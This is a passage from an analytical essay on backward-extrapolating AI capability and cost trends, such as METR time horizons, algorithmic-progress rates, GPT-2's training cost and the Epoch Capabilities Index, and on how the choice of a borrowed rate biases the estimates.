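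Missing models can cause more trouble, because an early value that is too low makes growth look too fast. The earliest model on the programming leaderboard that METR used was Claude 3 Haiku, though the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much higher. METR saw a likely case of this distortion in mathematics, where a data set without early 2024 models produced a steeper trend than a more complete one. Before borrowing a rate, a forecaster should check that its early points come from the best models of their time.

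### The same drivers of progress

Two capabilities are more likely to grow at the same rate if the same improvements raise both. Peters gives this as the reason his doubling time for hacking, 5 months, is similar to METR's 7 months for software. Larger models, better algorithms, training on human feedback and longer reasoning probably helped with both.

The no-reasoning study is the clearest case of a driver that helps one capability and not the other. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out. A test that forbids written reasoning excludes those gains, so METR's rate was too fast for it. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted without any early measurements that the rate would be too fast, but not by how much.

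Obstacles that exist in only one field are harder to judge. In a sample of failed attempts at operating a computer, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem that hardly matters in programming. The horizon for computer use was much shorter than the one for software but grew at a similar rate. Someone who knew only about the clicking problem might have expected slower growth. An obstacle can lower capability without slowing its growth, for instance if models steadily overcome the obstacle while they improve at everything else.

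Automatic scoring is another driver to look for. Companies can train a model by trial and error on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers. This kind of training is slower and more expensive for work that an expert has to judge. A forecaster who borrows a software growth rate for such work will probably get a starting value that is too low.

### The same period

In the test on GPT-2, choosing the wrong years caused a larger error than choosing the wrong field. The software rate for 2019 onward gave an estimate 8 times too low. Lyptus's cyber rate for 2024 onward came from the right field, but its estimate was 24 times too low because hacking ability had grown more slowly before 2024. Growth in software ability also sped up, which is why METR's most recent rate gives an absurd result when extended back to 2019.

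A forecaster should borrow a rate that covers the years between the starting value and the anchor. If growth changed partway through, using a separate rate for each part of the period is better than applying the latest rate throughout.

Even a borrowed growth rate that covers the same years can give a poor estimate. Since 2024, METR's software horizon has doubled every 89 days and Lyptus's cyber horizon every 5.7 months. Projecting Opus 4.6's 3.2-hour horizon back two years gives 39 seconds at the software rate and about 10 minutes at the cyber rate, a 16-fold difference. METR's long-run rate, a doubling every 196 days, gives 14 or 15 minutes, much closer to the cyber result. That agreement looks like a coincidence, because the long-run rate includes several slower years outside this period.

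AISI's comparison is more encouraging. AISI recalculated METR's software trend at 80% reliability, starting with o1-preview in late 2024, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is close to the 4.7 months it found for cyber tasks at the same reliability over roughly the same period. If we start from the 16-minute cyber horizon that AISI gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate for one year earlier is 2.2 minutes at the software rate and 2.7 minutes at the cyber rate, so borrowing the software rate lowers the estimate by only about 20%.

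This is the best match in any of the cyber series, but it might not have been visible earlier. The same software rate, again applied over one year, would have given a starting value 2.6 times lower than AISI's November 2025 cyber estimate of 8 months would have. Two rates can agree at one point and differ a few months later, especially when each depends on only a few models.

### The same measure and reliability level

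A doubling time for horizons applies only to horizons, not to success rates. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts a year later. Dividing 73% by a year's growth at a 4.2-month doubling time gives an estimate of 10% for April 2025, but the measured value just before then was zero. Projecting forward at the same rate would soon give a score above 100%. A forecaster with a percentage score has to convert it to a horizon first, and that conversion carries risks.

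Even two horizons can measure different things, because each depends on whom the researchers timed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from a hacking competition and found that the AI horizon changed with the share of top human teams that counted as experts. The choice of experts affects the growth rate only if their advantage over other people depends on task length. Suppose experts need t^0.8 minutes for a task that takes other professionals t minutes. When the horizon measured in other professionals' time doubles, the horizon measured in experts' time grows by a factor of only 1.74, so its doubling time is 25% longer.

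The choice of tasks can also change the rate. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were largely the same, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over three years, the old rate implies about 100-fold growth and the new one about 330-fold. A forecaster who borrowed the new rate to estimate capability in another field three years before a measurement would therefore get a value 3.3 times lower than with the old rate, although nothing about that field had changed.

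The reliability level matters less if the success curve has the same slope for every model. The 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon (a fifth, at METR's typical slope of 0.6), so both horizons have the same doubling time. METR describes its 50% and 80% trends as very similar, and AISI's November 2025 estimate of an 8-month doubling time applied to both levels.

In a study of office work, by contrast, the 50% and 70% horizons grew at different rates. Researchers at MIT collected 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged how well AI had done some 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. Clark quotes their finding that, between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 3 or 4 hours to a week, while the 70% horizon rose from 1 minute to 1 hour. If a week means 40 working hours, the 50% horizon grew about 11-fold and the 70% horizon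 60-fold. Projecting the 70% horizon back from 1 hour at the 50% horizon's growth rate gives a starting value of about 5 minutes, five times the measured value.

The success curves are unusually flat, which explains most of this. The two horizons imply a slope of about 0.11 in 2024 and 0.16 in 2025, both below the 0.25 that METR treats as too weak for a useful horizon. When the curve is this flat, a small change in success rates can move the 70% horizon much further than the 50% horizon. A forecaster can more confidently borrow a growth rate from one reliability level for another when long tasks are clearly harder for the models than short ones.

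### Applying the conditions to the audits

In the accounting example, today's best model has a 4-hour horizon for audits, and the analyst wants the value from three years ago. The models are the same ones that METR follows in software, and the 4-hour measurement uses the same 50% level. For this period, the analyst should use METR's rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, rather than its rate since 2019, a doubling every seven months. The faster rate gives a starting value of about 44 seconds, compared with just under 7 minutes at the slower rate.

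The condition about drivers is harder to meet. If companies can check audits automatically, as they check code, the software rate may be reasonable. If an experienced accountant has to judge each one, progress was probably slower, and the starting value would be higher than 44 seconds. For example, at the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's software, the starting value would be 69 minutes.

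## Borrowed rates for falling costs

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress: the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Despite the name, it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. If a forecaster knows how much computation went into a recent model, they can borrow a rate of algorithmic progress and estimate what the same capability would have cost years before anyone built it:

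starting value = anchor × (yearly factor)^years

The yearly factor is how many times less computation developers need each year. With a factor of 3, the model would have taken 3 times as much computation one year ago and 9 times as much two years ago. To estimate a cost in money, the forecaster multiplies the yearly factor by a second factor for the yearly fall in hardware prices.

This starting value is the formula's estimate of what developers would have had to spend in 2020 to train a model as capable as today's with the methods of the time. Nobody trained such a model then, so the value is more hypothetical than a missing time horizon. GPT-3 had some time horizon at auditing accounts, even though nobody measured it.

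### Published rates

For years, the standard estimate was that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 per year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this computation halved about every eight months. The estimate assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the paper's researchers, calls that assumption clearly false. It cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

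Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a factor of about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and related it to training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated by comparing models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a training recipe but differ in computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the yearly factor is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This factor depends heavily on which family is used to estimate k. Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

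*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, measures only how fast the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls after a model first reaches it. For each level, the paper fits a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any before them. Across levels, the median factor by which the required computation fell each year was 16, and a weighted average was nearly 60. Factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, and the highest came from less than seven months of data.

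The table applies these factors to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

| Rate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Factor over five years | Computation needed in September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
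| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 7.6 months | 243 | 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 4.6 months | 7,776 | 3.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Catch-up, median | 16 | 3 months | 1 million | 4.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60 | 2 months | 780 million | 3.0 × 10³³ FLOP |

The highest estimate is 3.2 million times the lowest. Even within Ho and colleagues' range, the five-year factor could be from 1 to about 310 million.

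Catch-up rates are the riskiest to borrow. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the computation. Developers couldn't do this before the first strong model existed, so a forecaster who extends a catch-up rate back past that point assumes savings that weren't available.

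Researchers also dispute the catch-up rate itself. A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the estimate depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computation. The author removed both and got 44× per year instead of nearly 60×, while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. The author expected a factor of about 20 over the following year and the commenter's forecast implied about 13, so they disagreed less than it first appeared.

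The essay's best guess for all software progress is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The essay's author finds this hard to believe because the two designs aren't very different.

### Gains that depend on scale

Part of the explanation may be that new methods save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training old and new designs at several sizes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29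 times less to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run.

This happens when error falls faster with computation for the new design than for the old one. Suppose the error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−α′) for the new one, where C is computation and α′ is larger than α. Setting the two errors equal gives:

saving ∝ C^(1 − α ÷ α′)

The exponent is positive, so the saving grows with the size of the old design's training run. Using a single yearly factor assumes that the saving is the same at every size, which is true if the two exponents are equal.

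Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. They estimated that methods had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, or about 2.1 times per year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years might be only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times per year. That is slower than the hardware improvement they take from Moore's law, which is 32-fold in ten years.

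The standard factor of 3 per year would therefore be badly wrong for a small model. Over ten years it implies a 59,000-fold gain, so applying it to a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP would overestimate the compute needed ten years earlier by a factor of about 3,000.

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. A constant yearly factor spreads these gains evenly over the period. But Transformers date from 2017, so a forecaster estimating a cost in 2019 shouldn't count the savings from switching to them.

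*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for this kind of scale dependence and judged it negligible. But it relied on historical models, whose computation grew as their methods improved, so the effects of scale and method are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could vary size and design independently, which makes their evidence more direct, but their experiments were small. Their LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. They also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

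*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, tested combinations of training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Going from the 2019 combination to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 1.57 per year, about half the standard rate. This supports the finding that progress is slow at small scale, but it also shows that much of the progress comes from data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

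The study also shows why forecasters shouldn't calculate a rate by multiplying separate improvements. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but a rate of 1.57 times per year gives only a 15-fold gain over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with changes to model design, which together gave a 7.9-fold gain even though their separate effects multiplied to 21.7.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales and illustrates it with an extreme case:

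capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is the training computation. If T is smaller than A, better algorithms make no difference. A small enough model would then have needed the same computation years ago as it does today, while a large one would have needed much more. The paper also suggests that progress may have been slow at small scale partly because developers were building ever larger models, and so found methods that work best at large scale. If so, estimates of the computation a small model needed in the past wouldn't change, but the small-scale rate would be a poor guide to periods when researchers had different priorities.

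### What GPT-2 cost in 2019

GPT-2 offers a rare test of these rates because people know roughly what it cost to train at the time and have since trained an equivalent model. Willison (2026) quotes the figures from Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla. OpenAI's original training run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours and cost about $43,000, at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, Karpathy's open-source project, nanochat, beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 evaluations after training for 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. He calculates that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 per year.

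Suppose the forecaster knows only the $73 and not the 2019 cost. Under Moore's law, as Gundlach and colleagues use it, hardware gets 1.41 times cheaper per year, or 11.3 times over seven years. The table combines this hardware rate with several borrowed software rates. One comes from image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

| Borrowed software rate | Yearly factor | Estimated cost in 2019 | Compared with $43,000 |
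|---|---|---|---|
| Language models at 10¹⁶ FLOP (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.35 | $6,700 | 6.4 times too low |
| Language models at 10¹⁹ FLOP (Dwarkesh) | 1.57 | $19,000 | 2.2 times too low |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.68 | $31,000 | 1.4 times too low |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | $1.8 million | 42 times too high |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | $230 million | 5,400 times too high |
| Catch-up, median | 16 | $220 billion | 5 million times too high |

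The standard rate for language models gives a much worse estimate than the rate for image recognition. Software would have had to improve by a factor of about 1.76 per year to reproduce the known cost, assuming hardware followed Moore's law.

Scale dependence probably explains much of this. The January run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to nanochat's documentation, about 300 times less than the 2023 scale that Gundlach and colleagues use. GPT-2 was also already a Transformer, and the switch to Transformers accounts for most of the measured progress since 2012. Separately, the catch-up rate covers only 2023 to 2025, so applying it over seven years extends it far outside that period.

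The Dwarkesh rate comes close partly because it isn't fully independent of the test. Its 2019 starting point is GPT-2's recipe with a public data set much like the one OpenAI used. The rate is a good choice for this estimate, but its success is little evidence of how well a rate transfers to another kind of model.

The known cost is approximate because it is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price and leaves out failed runs and experiments. The date is also debatable. If the forecaster counts from November 2019, when OpenAI released the full-size model, the standard rate gives about $570,000, which is 13 times too high instead of 42. Neither problem is large enough to make the factors of 6 and 16 acceptable.

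The anchor depends on how hard people have tried to reduce the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes one of Karpathy's earlier attempts, about five years after the original. Starting from $672, the Dwarkesh rate gives a 2019 cost of $36,000, which is too low by a factor of only 1.2. The cost then fell another ninefold by January 2026, and by March nanochat's contributors had cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, mostly by changing the data set. At the same hourly price, that would reduce the anchor to about $48. Using the March figure instead of the January one would lower a forecaster's estimate of the 2019 cost by about a third.

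### Ajeya Cotra's borrowed halving time

The best-known forecast to borrow a rate of algorithmic progress is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation done by a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She also had to estimate how quickly that requirement would fall. Nobody had built such a system, so she started from the rate of progress in image recognition and assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She applied the rate forward from 2020, but a backward estimate that borrows a rate has the same problem, because progress in one field may be faster or slower than in another.

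The 16-month halving time comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They re-implemented 15 models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

According to Epoch AI's essay, Cotra assumed slower progress partly because researchers can optimise for benchmarks, which may then exaggerate progress. Researchers could not optimise for transformative AI in the same way because it had no benchmark.

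Hernandez and Brown, by contrast, think their 44-fold figure may greatly underestimate progress in image classification, because their study starts from a level that AlexNet had already reached. They argue that before anyone achieves a capability, existing methods might need an astronomical amount of computation to reach it, or might never do so. The improvements that first make it possible can therefore save far more computation than later refinements do.

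Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains how the choice of target score affects how much algorithms appear to have improved. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with moderately more computation, so algorithms appear to have improved little. If it is hard, old methods may need vastly more computation, and almost all the improvement appears to come from algorithms. A halving time from image recognition therefore describes progress towards a particular score, and a different score would have given Cotra a different rate to adjust.

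Later estimates for the same field differed. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, another forecast of transformative AI, uses a rate for image recognition of 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, or a halving about every nine months. In the GPT-2 test, that rate would have given a cost of about $520,000, 12 times too high. The close match from the 16-month rate was therefore partly luck. The model also includes a "domain transfer multiplier", which lets the user assume that progress towards transformative AI is faster or slower than progress in image recognition. The multiplier makes this judgement explicit, but the user still has to choose its value.

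A 16-month halving time reduces the computation needed 181-fold over ten years. If a forecaster doubles the halving time to 32 months to allow for an unsolved task, the reduction is only 13-fold.

Cotra's adjustment now looks like a mistake, at least for the largest language models. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Epoch AI's essay cites the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that the forecast may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress, and says that her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s. Nobody can check the computation estimate directly until someone builds the system. The concern about benchmarks is still reasonable, though the essay's author thinks it should lower estimates of progress only slightly, because some of the models' gains carry over to other tasks.

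### Token prices

Forecasters can also estimate what it would have cost in the past to use a capability, rather than to train it. Companies usually charge for language models by the token. *Ode to relentless engineering* (Duraisamy, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a fall in price from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about 7 cents in late 2024, a 286-fold drop in two years, or about 17-fold per year. Duraisamy adds that the rate depends on the capability being measured, so a forecaster should borrow a rate for models of similar ability to the one being studied.

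Prices also fall for reasons other than technical progress. *Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, looked only at open models to limit the effect of competition, then removed the effect of falling hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, quotes its estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3-fold per year. If we combine that rate with Moore's law and project the 7 cents back two years, we get about $1.26 per million tokens, about a sixteenth of the actual price of $20. Profit margins, competition and the choice of capability level could account for some of the difference. The lower rate is better for estimating how efficient the technology was, and a rate measured on prices is better for estimating what customers paid.

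A price per token still isn't the cost of getting something done. If a user can recognise failures and try again, with the same chance of success each time, the average cost is:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Models that write out their reasoning can use many more tokens than older models. Suppose the price per token for auditing accounts fell 17-fold in a year, while tokens per attempt rose 10-fold and the success rate rose from 40% to 80%. The cost of a completed audit would then have fallen only 3.4-fold. A forecaster who started from today's cost per audit and borrowed the 17-fold rate would overestimate last year's cost by a factor of 5.

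The formula also doesn't work for tasks the older model could never do. If last year's model failed every time it attempted a particular audit, the audit had no price last year, but the formula would still produce one from a borrowed rate.

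## Why the same anchor behaves differently backward and forward

If a capability grows at a constant rate, borrowing the wrong rate causes an equally large error in both directions:

log₂(error factor) = elapsed time × (1 ÷ borrowed doubling time − 1 ÷ true doubling time)

In the audit example, borrowing a doubling time of 6 months when the true one is 12 makes the estimate for three years ago 8 times too low (3.75 minutes instead of 30) and the estimate for three years ahead 8 times too high (256 hours instead of 32).

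The past isn't automatically easier to estimate than the future. Estimating backward starts to differ from estimating forward when growth changes pace or the quantity approaches a limit. The two also differ in how much a forecaster can find out about what drives growth in each period.

### Three rates and GPT-4

METR's January 2026 table shows what a change of pace does to a backward estimate. It gives Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. GPT-4, released 986 days earlier, has a measured horizon of 3.5 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9. Suppose a forecaster had only the Opus 4.5 figure and one of METR's three doubling times:

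| Doubling time | Years it covers | Estimated GPT-4 horizon | Compared with the 3.5 minutes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 2024 onward | 9 seconds | 24 times too low |
| 130.8 days | 2023 onward | 1.7 minutes | 2 times too low |
| 196.5 days | 2019 onward | 10 minutes | 2.8 times too high |

Only the middle estimate falls inside GPT-4's confidence interval. This is a fairly easy test, because METR used both models to calculate that rate. The line joining the two models has a doubling time of about 151 days. METR's figure of 130.8 days comes from a line through all the record-setting models of the period, and GPT-4 lies above that line.

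Uncertainty in the anchor can't explain why the fastest growth rate fails. Opus 4.5's interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and extrapolating back from even 729 minutes would give GPT-4 a horizon of only about 20 seconds.

More than half of the error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from March to November 2023. METR also lists a November version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, so the measured horizon barely grew in those eight months. A doubling time of 88.6 days implies more than sixfold growth. From November 2023 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 89-fold, or one doubling every 116 days, and the 88.6-day doubling time overstates that growth by a factor of only 4. Both GPT-4 figures have wide intervals, so the measurements may have missed some growth in 2023.

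The slowest rate comes closer to METR's estimates over a longer period. Applying it backward from Opus 4.5 to GPT-3, released in May 2020, gives 16 seconds, compared with METR's original estimate of 9 seconds. That period includes more of the slow years METR used to calculate the rate.

### Growth that speeds up or slows down

The GPT-4 test follows a general rule. On a logarithmic chart, steady growth is a straight line, and accelerating growth is a curve that bends upward. A forecaster who uses the growth rate at the anchor draws a straight line tangent to the curve at that point. An upward-bending curve lies above this line on both sides, so the estimates are too low for both the past and the future. If growth is slowing, the curve bends downward, and both estimates are too high.

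The simplest case is a growth rate that changes by the same amount each year. If r is the number of doublings per year at the anchor, a is the yearly change in r, and t is the number of years from the anchor (negative for the past), then:

log₂(true value) = log₂(anchor) + r × t + ½ × a × t²

The forecaster's formula leaves out the last term. Because t is squared in that term, the error in doublings has the same sign and size backward and forward. Suppose the audit horizon now doubles twice a year, and this rate rises by half a doubling per year each year. Three years from the anchor in either direction, the missing term is 2.25 doublings, so both estimates are too low by a factor of about 4.8. The past estimate of 3.75 minutes should be about 18 minutes, and the future estimate of 256 hours should be about 1,200 hours.

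In practice a forecaster rarely knows the rate at the anchor and borrows an average over some past period instead. The direction of the error then depends on the period. If growth has been speeding up and continues to do so, the errors are as follows:

| Borrowed rate | Starting value | Future value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the anchor | too low | too low |
| Average from the starting date to the anchor | about right | too low |
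| Average over a longer past period | too high | too low |

If growth is slowing, the estimates that were too low become too high, and vice versa. A backward estimate is accurate if it uses the average growth rate for the years between the measurement and the date being estimated, even if the pace varied within them, because only the total growth matters. No such average exists for a forward estimate because the years it would cover haven't happened yet.

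The rule's forward prediction is hard to check with METR's data. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours. Projecting Opus 4.5 forward gives 9.4 hours at the fastest rate and 6.9 hours at the slowest. All three estimates are too low, as the rule predicts, and the fastest rate, which was the worst for GPT-4, comes closest. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's horizon includes all three.

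Growth can also speed up before the anchor and slow down after it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, estimates that horizons are growing about 10-fold per year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Suppose the anchor dates from the start of 2026 and growth slows to 3-fold per year at the start of 2027. Extrapolating the 10-fold rate three years back implies 1,000-fold growth when the true figure is about 300-fold, so the estimated starting value is 3.3 times too low. Extrapolating it two years ahead implies 100-fold growth instead of 30-fold, so the estimated future value is 3.3 times too high.

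### A check on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, offers a second test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Steady progress adds a fixed number of points per year, so a forecaster estimates earlier scores by subtracting points rather than dividing.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes two connected straight lines fitted to the record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break between them was on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before the break (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points per year after it (13 to 18).

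A newer analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, separates reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, from earlier ones. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points per year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024 with a score of 142.7, is a useful anchor because there are measured values on both sides of it:

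| Borrowed rate | GPT-4, March 2023 (measured: 126.2) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (measured: 162.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points per year | 118.0, or 8.2 too low | 163.3, or 0.9 too high |
| 6 points per year | 132.1, or 5.9 too high | 151.5, or 11.0 too low |

An error of 8 points is large enough to place the best model of March 2023 at about the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model that OpenAI was already selling.

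The faster rate gives a much better estimate forward than backward because the growth rate changed shortly before o1 and then remained steady. However, a forecaster in December 2024 couldn't have known the 14-point rate, because most of the models used to calculate it didn't exist yet.

Using both rates improves the backward estimate. Starting from o1 and subtracting 14 points per year back to September 2024, then 6 per year before that, gives about 130. This is still almost 4 points too high because, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance as well as faster growth. The two trend lines are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out. Subtracting this gap as well gives about 125, close to the measured value.

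Without early measurements of the capability, the forecaster has to borrow the date of the break too, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. If the two growth rates stay fixed, moving the break from one end of the interval to the other changes any estimate for a date before March 2023 by 10 points. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI dates a similar but smaller acceleration to October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another forum post, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and notes that several non-reasoning models fall on the faster trend. Ho and colleagues add that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

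The capability being estimated may also have no break. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, all of them dominated by programming and mathematics. A single straight line best fit the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. But if a series has no break, a forecaster who adds the 2024 one would get a starting value that is too high.

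Part of the bend might come from the scales. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions decide how large each interval is. A rise from 120 to 130 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160, and stretching one end of the scale could turn steady progress into acceleration or the reverse. METR's minutes are less arbitrary, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. It may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler raises but couldn't test. Stronger people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and recent growth would look too slow.

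### Growth with a shrinking doubling time

Some forecasters assume that growth will keep speeding up. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shortens as growth proceeds. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, used a curve of this kind, and critics dispute it. In a common version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling after the anchor takes d months, then:

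time for the next n doublings = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

time for the previous n doublings = d × (0.9⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.1

If d is 4.5 months, the first formula approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into the 45 months after the anchor. Going backward, each doubling took longer than the one after it, so the 45 months before the anchor contain only about 6.6 doublings. The table compares this curve with a plain exponential that doubles every 4.5 months.

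| Distance from the anchor | Plain exponential, both directions | Superexponential, backward | Superexponential, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 24 months | 40-fold | 17-fold | 150-fold |
| 36 months | 256-fold | 48-fold | 40,000-fold |
| 45 months | 1,024-fold | 96-fold | infinite |

If the superexponential curve is right and a forecaster uses the plain exponential, both estimates are too low, as the rule predicts, but the errors are no longer the same size. At 36 months from the anchor, the past estimate is too low by a factor of 5 and the future estimate by a factor of about 150.

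The forward estimate also depends far more on the 10%, which is a guess, than the backward one does. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon grows about 1,000-fold over the next 36 months, a fortieth of the growth in the table. Going back 36 months, it shrinks 94-fold instead of 48-fold, only about twice as much. So someone who is sure that growth is speeding up but doesn't know how quickly can still give a usable figure for the past.

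The existing data don't show which curve is right. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tried eight shapes on each of its four measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each shape to the earlier part of the record, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the three measures that sped up. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. This procedure only tests predictions six months ahead, so it doesn't show how a curve behaves several years before its first data point, where shapes that agree on recent models can differ widely.

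### Floors and ceilings

A quantity with an upper limit often follows an S-shaped curve. It grows almost exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. If the anchor is past the middle of the S, growth is already slowing, so using the rate at the anchor gives estimates that are too high for both earlier and later dates.

Test scores are a familiar case because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose the best model passes 97% of a set of audits and the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) double every six months. Six months ago the best model passed 94.2%, so the score grew by only 3%. Applying that 3% to every half-year gives a score of 81% three years ago. Halving the odds six times, from 32 to about 0.5, gives 34%. Three years ahead, the 3% rate gives an impossible 116%, while doubling the odds six times gives 99.95%.

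Here the forward mistake is easier to notice, because nobody would believe a score of 116%, but 81% looks ordinary. The problem is more extreme for a quantity that stopped growing long ago. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as an example, which has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the ramjet. Extrapolating backward at the current growth rate of zero would give propeller planes the same speed.

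A ceiling that growth reaches only after the anchor does not affect the starting value. If horizons level off in 2030, the horizon of a 2023 model stays the same. A forward forecaster has to guess when growth will level off, and the essay gives examples of guesses that were too early. The UN repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official forecasts repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released did not fit the prediction.

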